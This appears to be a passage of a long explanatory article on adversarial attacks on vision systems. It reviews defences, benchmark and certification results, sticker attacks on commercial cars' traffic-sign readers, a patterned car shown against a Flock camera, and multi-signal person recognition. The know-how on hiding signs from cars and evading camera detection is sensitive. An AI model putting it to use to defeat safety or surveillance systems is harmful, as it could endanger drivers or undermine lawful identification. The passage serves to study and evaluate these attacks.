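A purifier g alters the picture x before the classifier f receives it, so the system computes f(g(x)). The simplest purifiers blur the picture or compress it as a JPEG. Others are trained networks. HGD, one of the defences in the benchmark, is a denoiser trained so that the denoised picture produces the same features in the classifier's later layers as the unperturbed picture. DiffPure adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures.

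A diffusion purifier lets the defender keep an existing classifier, but it has to run a large network many times per picture. The defender also has to balance the amount of noise added, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases details that the classifier needs.

A test can easily overstate how well a purifier works if the attacker computes the perturbation on f alone, because the purifier g may then remove most of it. A better-informed attacker computes the gradient through both f and a purifier, averaging over several runs if the purifier is random.

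### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Unlike the defences above, it comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, R is 0.64.

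That is a small perturbation for a transfer attack. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by 16/255 gives an ℓ₂ norm of 24.3, about 38 times as large. An attack of that size can therefore mislead a smoothed model without contradicting the guarantee. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but makes the pictures harder to classify, and estimating the probabilities precisely can take thousands of noisy copies of each picture.

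### What the benchmark's defended results mean

The table gives success rates (%) from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. NRP is another trained purifier. DRA is the attack by Zhu and colleagues, who fine-tuned the surrogate so that its gradients point away from typical images of the picture's category.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Smoothing |
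|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 | 26.2 |
| Momentum | 40.6 | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 | 27.4 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 | 41.2 |
| L2T | 48.6 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 69.4 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 85.7 |
| L2T, chosen label | 0.2 | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Under weak attacks, the adversarially trained model has a higher error rate than DiffPure in the benchmark, but some of its errors may not be caused by the attacks. The benchmark counts every wrong answer and doesn't report how often this model misclassifies unaltered photographs.

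That error is probably just under 40%. The lowest rate for any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%, and most rates are only slightly higher, however strong the attack is on other models. The LTP generator fooled VGG-16 on 99.8% of images and I-FGSM fooled it on 36.5%, yet their rates on the adversarially trained model were 41.1% and 39.7%. Attacks of such different strength would be unlikely to have such similar rates if they were causing most of the errors.

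If the ordinary error is 38% and those answers stay wrong, the momentum attack, with a rate of 40.6%, changed only about 4% of the correct answers. MEF, OPS and DRA would have changed about 15%, 37% and 53%. Most attacks therefore barely affected this model, but OPS and DRA affected it substantially. The smoothed model's rates start at about 26%, probably because they also include ordinary errors.

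Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem because an ordinary error rarely produces the attacker's chosen label. Apart from OPS, no attack made the adversarially trained model output the chosen label on more than 0.3% of images. The HGD defence did far worse, and L2T produced its chosen label against it on 86.8% of images.

OPS obtained the chosen label on 19.7% of images from VGG-16, but on 45.2% from the adversarially trained model and 39.1% from DiffPure, which is hard to explain. Its five results against defences look like those of a moderately strong untargeted attack, so the benchmark may have counted any wrong label as a success in those tests. Someone should repeat the test before treating the results as a breakthrough.

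### Transfer attacks on leading defences

Djilani and colleagues avoided most of the scoring problem by counting how often an attack changes the model's prediction. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255. LGV, which attacks several copies of the surrogate that have been trained further, changed 90.1% of an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions.

The table gives the rates (%) for two defended models. Swin-L is a large transformer with one of the best defences on the RobustBench leaderboard. AutoAttack is a standard test in which the attacker has full access to the target.

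| Attack | What the attacker uses | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Ordinary surrogate | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| LGV | Ordinary surrogate | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| TREMBA | Ordinary surrogates and queries | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Square | Queries only | 16.1 | 8.7 |
| AutoAttack | Full access | 43.8 | 26.0 |

With this budget, adversarial training blocked almost every transfer attack, including those on a ResNet-50 that AutoAttack still often misled. Larger budgets weakened the protection. In a test of longer attacks, before any steps were added, the momentum attack changed 10.5% of the defended ResNet-50's predictions and LGV changed 15.2%. The table of these results omits the budget, but it was probably 16/255, because the rates on the ordinary model are too high for 4/255.

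These attacks used ordinary surrogates, which are a poor match for defended targets. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates raised the success rate against defended targets by an average of about 6.4 percentage points. Even so, the most successful attack on Swin-L, BASES, had a success rate of 12.6%, and it also used queries.

Models that did well against AutoAttack usually resisted transfer attacks too. An important exception was the model ranked second on the leaderboard, which combines a defended network with an ordinary one to regain accuracy on clean pictures. Several transfer attacks misled it more often than they misled older models with plain adversarial training. The team suspects that the ordinary network is the cause, because it resembles the surrogates that attackers normally use.

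### Training on covered pictures

Training a model on partly covered pictures can make it more resistant to stickers. Cutout, a common method, blanks out a random square of each picture. Another method fills the area with a pattern computed to fool the model, which is adversarial training with a patch instead of faint noise. Neither method guarantees that the model will resist a pattern that wasn't in its training data.

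PatchCleanser (2022) provides a guarantee by covering parts of the picture when the model is in use. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, where the attacker may place one patch of 5 by 5 pixels anywhere. The defence uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced five pixels apart, so at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is.

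The classifier labels the picture under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, it tries different second masks on each masked picture that received a minority label. If a minority label stays the same under all the second masks, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. The attacker now adds a patch, and mask M hides it. Under M the patched picture is identical to the clean one, so the classifier gives the correct label with M and any second mask. This settles every case:

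- If all the labels agree, they agree with the label under M, which is correct.
- If a minority label is wrong, adding M as the second mask changes it, so the defence rejects it.
- If the majority label is wrong, the correct label under M is in the minority and stays the same under every second mask, so the defence returns it.

The defender can check the assumption on a clean, labelled picture. With 36 masks, the check takes 666 predictions, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass the check.

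#### Traffic signs

PatchCleanser certified almost none of 2,000 photographs of German traffic signs when the classifier had ordinary training. One of its masks can hide the digits at the centre of a speed-limit sign, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on pictures covered by pairs of these masks, choosing central ones more often. The table gives accuracy in per cent for patches covering 2.4% of the picture.

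| Classifier and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, PatchCleanser | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, masked pictures | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, masked pictures | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

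With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy on patched signs. Training on masked pictures fixed this, but the fully defended ResNet-50 misread 6.3% of clean signs, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary, undefended model. The 85.7% in the last row may be too high, because the researchers computed the patches against the classifier without its defence. A stronger attack could lower it, but not below the certified 60.0%.

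### The newest certified results

In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob and Xiang (2025) extended such guarantees to images with several correct labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among a model's top k labels, which is a weaker guarantee than certifying a single answer. It still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of samples when the patch size reached 96 pixels.

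*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a gap in the masking defences. The usual certificate applies to a clean picture, but the picture a deployed system receives may already contain a patch. The system could run the same check on that picture, requiring every masked prediction to match the unmasked one. But if a patch has changed the unmasked prediction, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label and the check fails. The defence then can't certify its answer, even though the answer may be right.

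MRCert uses up to four masks at once to distinguish a clean picture from one with a single patch. It correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the pictures that a 16-pixel patch had made the classifier mislabel. PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, certified none of them.

The next table gives results (%) on ImageNet for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture. The last column gives the percentage of clean pictures for which the defence can also certify every version with one such patch.

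| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified | Certified with and without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 | Impossible |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | Impossible |
| VOT (smoothing) | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |
| CertMask | 84.5 | 75.5 | Not reported |

VOT belongs to a family of defences that classify many small pieces of a picture, such as narrow vertical strips, and take a vote. If a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping strips, each 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 50 of them. Changing 50 votes can reduce a lead by at most 100, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. Classifying strips lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, because a strip contains much less information than the whole picture.

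Certification is also slow. MRCert needed 34 hours on one graphics card for ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has by far the highest certified accuracy in the table, but its guarantee is doubtful. It uses a single round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them hide any given patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the predictions for the masked images disagree, the defence returns a label that appears exactly k times.

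The paper's theorems establish how many masks the defence needs and where to put them, but they don't prove that this vote is safe. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the correct label, "cat". The attacker can influence the predictions under all the other masks. If six of those are "dog" and the rest are "fox", "cat" and "dog" both appear exactly six times, and the rule can't choose between them. If one of the "fox" predictions were "cat" instead, only "dog" would appear exactly six times, and the rule would return "dog". Producing such a split may be difficult, but a certificate has to cover every possible patch. PatchCleanser's second round handles this kind of case, so the defence's lead of 13.4 points may come from a weaker check.

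#### Which objects the guarantees cover

All these results come from patches added to image files. The basic guarantee also assumes one patch of limited size and an otherwise unchanged picture. The printed glasses from 2016 covered about 6.5% of the picture, more than twice as much as the largest patch in the traffic-sign test. Several separate stickers on one sign break the single-patch assumption. Defences can allow for two patches, but Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any 224-by-224-pixel picture against two 48-by-48-pixel patches. The certificates in the table apply to classifiers with fixed labels, not to open-set face recognition.

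### Shared weaknesses

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue in a July 2026 study that defences of the same kind push models towards similar behaviour, so an attack that defeats one may defeat the others. They computed perturbations through one diffusion purifier and tested them on other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and newer diffusion methods. With a budget of only 4/255, the perturbations succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

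If this holds in practice, keeping a purifier private gives little protection when the attacker can download a similar one. Switching at random between purifiers would not help much either, because one perturbation could defeat them all.

Every system in the purifier test used the same classifier, so the attacker knew the target's classifier but not its purifier. The team argues that the shared classifier can't explain the result alone, since perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers. That is good evidence that the purifiers themselves share weaknesses, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work against an unknown classifier, which is what an outsider usually faces.

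The argument is less worrying for adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of defended models resemble one another more than those of ordinary models do, as the theory predicts. But even attacks built on defended surrogates rarely fooled the best defended targets at a perturbation limit of 4/255, although stronger attacks could succeed more often.

### Whether to publish a defence

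Publishing a defended model lets others test it, but also gives attackers a surrogate for similar models. Even if the developer announces only that a model has a defence, attackers learn which kind of surrogate to use.

The averages from *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* allow a rough estimate of how much announcing the defence helps an attacker. On ImageNet, switching from an ordinary surrogate to a moderately robust one raised the error of defended targets by 2.6 points but lowered that of ordinary targets by 25.0. An attacker choosing between the two should therefore use the ordinary surrogate unless they are at least 91% sure that the target is defended. Learning for certain that it is defended gains them only 2.6 points. Secrecy helps the defender only slightly in this case, and an attacker can reduce its value further by using an ensemble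 of both kinds of surrogate.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from running AutoAttack on the model, and Djilani and colleagues found AutoAttack results a useful guide to how well a model resists transfer attacks. Without such tests, a defender may not discover that a purifier fails once the attacker takes it into account.

*PubDef* (2023) is a defence designed specifically against transfer attacks from public models. The defender can download the same surrogates as the attacker and prepare for attacks from them. According to the paper, the protection also extends to public models that the defender didn't know about. *PubDef* assumes that the attacker can't refine the attack through repeated queries, so the defender still has to limit queries.

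The study of transparency recommends combining secrecy with a mixture of defences. The purifier results suggest that the mixture should include different kinds of defence, because one attack may defeat several purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not test whether attacks transfer between kinds, such as from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier, so we still don't know how much protection such a mixture would add.

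## When the target sees an object many times

Most of the success rates so far are for single pictures, but a camera usually takes many pictures of the same object. An attack on the whole system may have to work in every picture or in only one.

### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Suppose a car's camera gets 20 looks at a stop sign as the car approaches, and a sticker hides the sign from the detector with a probability of 0.9 in each look. If the looks are independent, the chance that the sticker hides the sign in all 20 is

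0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If one detection is enough for the car to react, this attack fails on about 88% of approaches. In 2018, a weaker attack used stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames. At that rate, the stickers would hide the sign in all 20 independent looks on about one approach in 9,000.

An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs only one success. If each look has a 0.9 probability of success, the chance of failing all 20 times is 0.1²⁰, so the car will almost certainly detect the false sign at least once.

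Dodging face recognition is like hiding a sign, because the attack has to keep working. In the corridor experiment with computed makeup, the system recognised the wearers in 1.22% of frames. Over 100 independent frames at that rate, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.0122)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.71

A disguise that works in almost 99% of frames would therefore usually fail at some point, if a single match is enough to identify the wearer.

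### Similar frames and alert rules

Frames of a real video are not independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next.

Suppose the 100 frames of a face form ten groups of ten, and the system recognises the person either in every frame of a group or in none. That leaves only ten independent chances, and the probability of at least one match falls from 71% to 12%. If the 20 looks at the stop sign form four such groups of five, the chance of hiding it throughout rises from 12% to 66%. Correlation between frames therefore helps an attacker trying to hide something when the system needs only one correct answer.

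The risk of being matched also varies from person to person. The system did not match 12 of the 20 makeup wearers in any frame, so using the same 1.22% rate for everyone overstates the risk for most of them and understates it for the others.

Many systems wait for several matches before they act. The table shows, in per cent, how this changes the results if the looks are independent.

| Correct answers needed | Car detects the hidden sign (20 looks, each 10% likely to be correct) | System identifies the disguised face (100 frames, each 1.22% likely to be correct) |
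|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 71 |
| 2 | 61 | 35 |
| 3 | 32 | 12 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The system in the makeup experiment waited for seven frames before raising an alert. Seven matches would be extremely unlikely if the frames were independent. Correlation between frames can make a long series of matches much more likely, although it makes at least one match less likely. In the example with ten groups, one recognised group supplies ten matches at once, so the chance of an alert is 12% whether the rule requires one match or seven.

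Requiring more detections also makes it harder for an attacker to get the car to accept a false sign. The middle column gives the chance that the car accepts one when each look has a 10% chance of detecting it. Requiring three detections instead of one lowers that chance from 88% to 32%, but it lowers the chance of detecting a hidden real sign by the same amount. A designer can't protect against both attacks by changing only the required number of detections.

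### Thirty tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide signs from four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. (A different team made the benchmark of transfer attacks.) Each car has a camera that reads signs and a display that shows them to the driver. Car 1 recognises stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limits, and car 2 recognises both. The team did not reveal which model was which and reported the results to all the manufacturers.

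The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were RP₂ (the sticker attack that Eykholt and colleagues used on detectors in 2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. On the original surrogates, the rebuilt versions of RP₂ and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and SIB exceeded its published rate.

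The researchers computed stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. They put the signs on an empty rooftop car park and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. This meant never showing the stop sign before passing it, or not showing the speed limit at the moment of passing, which is when these cars display a new limit.

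Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign make 30 combinations. The table shows successful attacks out of total runs.

| Attack and surrogate | Transfer rate in the original paper (%) | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v5 | 18.9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP₂, Faster R-CNN | 18.9 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
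| SIB, YOLO v5 | 46.1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 46.1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 89.8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 89.8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

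Those published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate and had previously misled an unidentified commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars. RP₂ had the lowest rate, yet it hid the stop sign from car 2 three times out of three. On that car, RP₂ worked only when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN, and SIB worked only when it was YOLO v5.

Three runs can't rule out a moderate success rate for any one combination, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, so their average success rate is probably no more than a few per cent under these conditions.

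Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too confident, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands. The team tested one model from each of only four brands, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

### Signs that stay in memory

The team suspected that many attacks failed because the cars store a sign once they have detected it. To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds and then covered it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been.

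Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded to the sign in every test, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. These cars seem to store the sign's position until they have passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. They inferred it from the cars' behaviour, since they couldn't inspect the software.

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work from the moment the sign comes within range. One detection at 40 metres is enough for the car to show the sign later, even if the sticker hides it at every closer distance.

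However, memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars. Car 1 resisted every attack despite showing no sign of this memory, while car 2 has it and was the only car that any attack misled. Part of the explanation may be the scoring rule, which counted an attack as failed if the stop sign appeared on the display at any time before the car passed it. Even on car 1, the sticker therefore had to work for the whole approach. Car 1 may also keep detections for a few seconds, which the memory test would have missed because its shortest delay was 20 seconds.

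The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide, too. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole distance on about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because successive views from a slow car are more alike.

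The successes on car 2 suggest that the looks were far from independent. If approaches were independent, an attack with a 9% chance per approach would succeed three times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts, but two different stickers did so. Either the stickers worked in nearly every look, or success in one look made success in the next much more likely.

### A score for the whole approach

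Most earlier studies averaged an attack's success over frames or distances, but two attacks with the same average can have opposite outcomes against a car that remembers the signs it detects. If a sticker never hides a sign in the far half of the approach and always hides it in the near half, its average success rate is 50%, yet the attack always fails because the car has already detected the sign in the far half. A false sign that the car never detects in the far half and always detects in the near half also averages 50%, but that attack always succeeds.

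Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a score for each kind of attack:

hiding = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t))

appearing = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − gᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

Here d is the distance over which the system can normally detect the sign, divided into n stretches. In stretch i, the hiding attack works in a fraction fᵢ of frames, and the false sign appears in a fraction gᵢ. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time in which the system can detect and store a sign. In that time the car travels v·t metres, so the system has d/(v·t) chances to store the sign as the car approaches. The exponent is each stretch's equal share of these chances.

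With five chances and a 50% success rate on each, a hiding attack scores 3% and an appearing attack scores 97%. The team proved that an appearing attack never scores lower than a hiding attack with the same success rates.

They then printed the attacks and measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. The next table compares the average rate per frame with the new hiding score, both in per cent. The white-box columns show results for the model the team used to compute the attack, and the transfer columns show averages over six other detectors.

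| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

RP₂'s white-box score is low mainly because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but the formula multiplies the rates for different distances, so high rates at other distances can't offset the low one.

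The average transfer score for the three attacks is 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% from the car tests than to the 51.6% from the original papers. Much of the gap between the papers and the cars may therefore come from the stricter way of counting success rather than from better models in the cars.

RP₂ and FTE score higher on unfamiliar detectors than on their own surrogates, despite lower rates per frame, probably because the six detectors differ widely. If RP₂ had worked equally well on all six, its transfer score would have been below 6.6%. A few detectors that it misled at nearly every distance probably raised the average. Results for the cars were similarly split, with two combinations that always worked and 28 that never did.

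The scores also depend heavily on t, which the team could not measure precisely. The memory tests showed only that one second was enough, so the team averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. Putting RP₂'s white-box rates into the formula for 30 mph gives a score of about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. The formula assumes that the chances are independent, so it probably makes hiding look harder than it is. The formula is better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often an attack will fool a particular car.

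Measuring success over a whole approach instead of per frame can change which attack appears stronger. Measured per frame on the surrogate, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. Over the whole approach, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. In transfer tests, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

A refinement meant to make false signs work over a wider range of distances raised RP₂'s average detection rate per frame from below 70% to above 80%. The share of approaches to a sign that produced at least one detection rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

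These results suggest that false signs are the more serious threat to a car that stores detections. But the team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the scores for appearing attacks come from research models and the formula. A car might require several detections before storing a sign, or check the sign against a map, and either would make a false sign less effective. A map could not have affected the rooftop tests, because the signs there were temporary.

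If a car stores the signs it detects, a defence against a hiding attack only has to restore the correct answer once during the approach, but a defence against an appearing attack has to work every time.

### An earlier success against one car

A sticker can also make the classifier mistake one sign for another. If the car keeps its first reading of a sign, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away and small. If the car replaces that reading whenever it later gets a different one, the speed limit the car displays depends on the last reading before it passes the sign.

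In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues in Harman's automotive security unit attacked the speed-limit reader of a production car. They could see only the car's final output, so they computed the adversarial signs on their own classifiers. These were trained on about 11,400 photographs of German signs showing eight speed limits, and were at least 98% accurate.

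Their method averaged over random views, like the earlier work of Athalye's group. They generated new views at every step rather than choosing a fixed set at the start. Each step used only 32 views, but over 3,000 steps they optimised each sign across 96,000. They also penalised colours other than shades of grey, so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. Even so, the perturbations had to be fairly strong to survive printing.

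Before the tests, the team expected fewer than 5% of its signs to transfer. It reported that some consistently misled the car in drive-by tests, and called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

That result is good evidence that a sign computed without access to a car's software can mislead the car in traffic conditions. It doesn't show how many cars are vulnerable, since the later attack succeeded just as consistently against car 2, but the same stickers had no effect on car 1. The 2019 attack also changed only which speed limit the car read and didn't hide the sign, so its success doesn't contradict the finding that hiding signs is difficult.

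### The patterned car at Def Con

In August 2026, a different kind of test drew much more public attention. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, had spent a year on noRecognition, a project that generates patterns meant to stop detection software from recognising people and vehicles. At the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he and the YouTube channel Donut Media drove a patterned 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, model and colour.

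Swearingen told reporters the demonstration had proved that the pattern worked. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as one. The article also notes that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

TechSpot reported that Swearingen had run about 31 million tests and that his system had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes the tests as digital. The system generates a pattern, checks whether a detector still finds the object, and uses the result to improve the next pattern.

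The 11 detectors are the surrogates and the Flock camera is the target. The 31 million tests show how thoroughly Swearingen searched for patterns that mislead the surrogates. They provide almost no evidence about the camera, because a pattern chosen from millions of attempts may fit those 11 detectors especially well. The printed pattern also had to work in daylight, at a distance and on the curved surfaces of a car.

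Swearingen's system may have found a different pattern for each of the 11 detectors, which would be a much weaker result than finding one pattern that defeated them all. He told Fast Company that beating a single model was "a solved problem" for him and that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many models.

Some coverage went further than the evidence. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) took success on the 11 detectors to mean that the patterns could also fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI, a face recognition service. TechSpot reported only that the detectors included software used in systems associated with those companies. A commercial product may use a retrained version of an open model, with its own thresholds and other checks. Jalopnik also noted that the project's material gives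 little technical explanation of how the patterns work.

Donut Media's video, which appeared by early September, showed less favourable results. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera easily detected the plain car and still detected it after the team applied the pattern, which at times seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to respond only after the team extended the covering so far that the article called the result "wildly impractical".

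The plain car was a useful control, but the published accounts include no test with an ordinary wrap covering the same area, so much of the final success may be due simply to covering the car. The accounts also omit the number of passes. If the pattern worked on three passes out of three, its true success rate could still be well below 100%, as in the tests on commercial signs.

A driver who wanted to avoid being tracked would have to evade many cameras. With a 90% chance of evading each one, the chance of evading all 20 would be about 12% if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since cameras from one company may run the same software, and a pattern that worked against one might work against most of them. An update to that software could also make the pattern fail on all of those cameras at once.

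A car that evaded the detector would still appear in the recording, where a person could see it. Carscoops remarked that the patterned Yaris would be easy to pick out among a million other cars. The attack might therefore keep the car out of an automatic search but make it easier for a witness or investigator to find.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't quickly develop defences against them. That is a reasonable precaution for his purpose, but it prevents outsiders from testing his claims independently. He also has a commercial interest in those claims, having raised more than $130,000 from the public for patterned clothing by the end of August. None of the reports on the demonstration or the video included a response from Flock.

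Swearingen's interview on the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* treated person detection and face recognition as different problems. A patterned shirt might stop a detector from marking its wearer as a person, but it doesn't change the wearer's face, which a separate face detector can still find in the same picture.

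## Systems that identify people by several signals

A pattern on someone's face or shirt changes only the part of their appearance it covers. If the face model fails, a system that also compares how people walk or checks their tickets can still use that evidence.

### What a face perturbation doesn't change

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt et al., 2025) describes FarSight, a system that recognises people in video by face, gait (the way they walk) and body shape. FarSight turns the face into an embedding of 512 numbers. Separate networks turn gait, taken from a series of full-body pictures, into 8,192 numbers and body shape into 2,048. FarSight's designers trained the body-shape network with descriptions such as "long torso" and "short torso" to make it depend less on clothing. Printed glasses or makeup cover only a small part of a full-length picture, and the attacker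 didn't design them to affect the gait or body-shape network.

Clothes rarely identify anyone by themselves, but they help a system link pictures of the same person. When someone walks behind an obstacle and reappears, FarSight's tracking software compares their appearance with stored descriptions of the people it has been following, and treats a close enough match as the same person. Linking people between cameras is called re-identification, which *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats as a separate task from identification. If only one of two cameras gets a clear view of someone's face, a system can use matching clothes to apply the name from that camera's recording to the other's.

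Other evidence doesn't depend on a picture of the person. An airport gate reads a passport, a car park records number plates, and a mobile network records which phones were nearby. TechRadar's *Your Wi-Fi router could identify you without a camera, phone, or permission* reports that researchers used Wi-Fi signals to identify people with nearly 100% accuracy in a test of 197 people. Identifying someone in a group that small is much easier than finding a stranger in a city, but the method doesn't use an image that a printed pattern could alter.

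Document checks can be weak. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, document-checking software had "soberingly poor results" in a US government test.

### Combining the scores

Fusion combines the scores for several signals into one decision. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

S = w₁ · face + w₂ · gait + w₃ · body

The weights add up to 1, and the system reports a match if S reaches a threshold. The table shows an invented example with a threshold of 0.5.

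| Situation | Face, gait and body scores | Weights | Total | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Attack on the face | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.45 | No |
| Same attack, but the system distrusts the face | 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | Yes |

The attack succeeds when the weights are fixed, even though gait and body shape still match well, but it fails when the system detects that the face is unreliable and gives it less weight.

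FarSight estimates the quality of the face and uses this estimate, a number q between 0 and 1, to blend different ways of combining the scores. In the example, blending the two sets of weights gives a total of

0.45q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.60 − 0.15q

The match stands as long as q is at most two thirds, so the system doesn't have to reject the face completely. FarSight learns its combinations from data, and its real scores use a different scale.

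#### When the system would notice

A quality estimate should fall when the face is tiny, blurred, turned away or covered. It may not fall when a perturbed face appears in a sharp, well-lit picture, because tampering doesn't necessarily reduce picture quality. The system would then still give a high weight to a misleading score.

Disagreement between the signals is another clue, but it is ambiguous. A low face score with high gait and body scores could mean that someone has altered their face, or that the person is a stranger with a similar build and walk. A system that always discarded the face score in such cases would accept many strangers.

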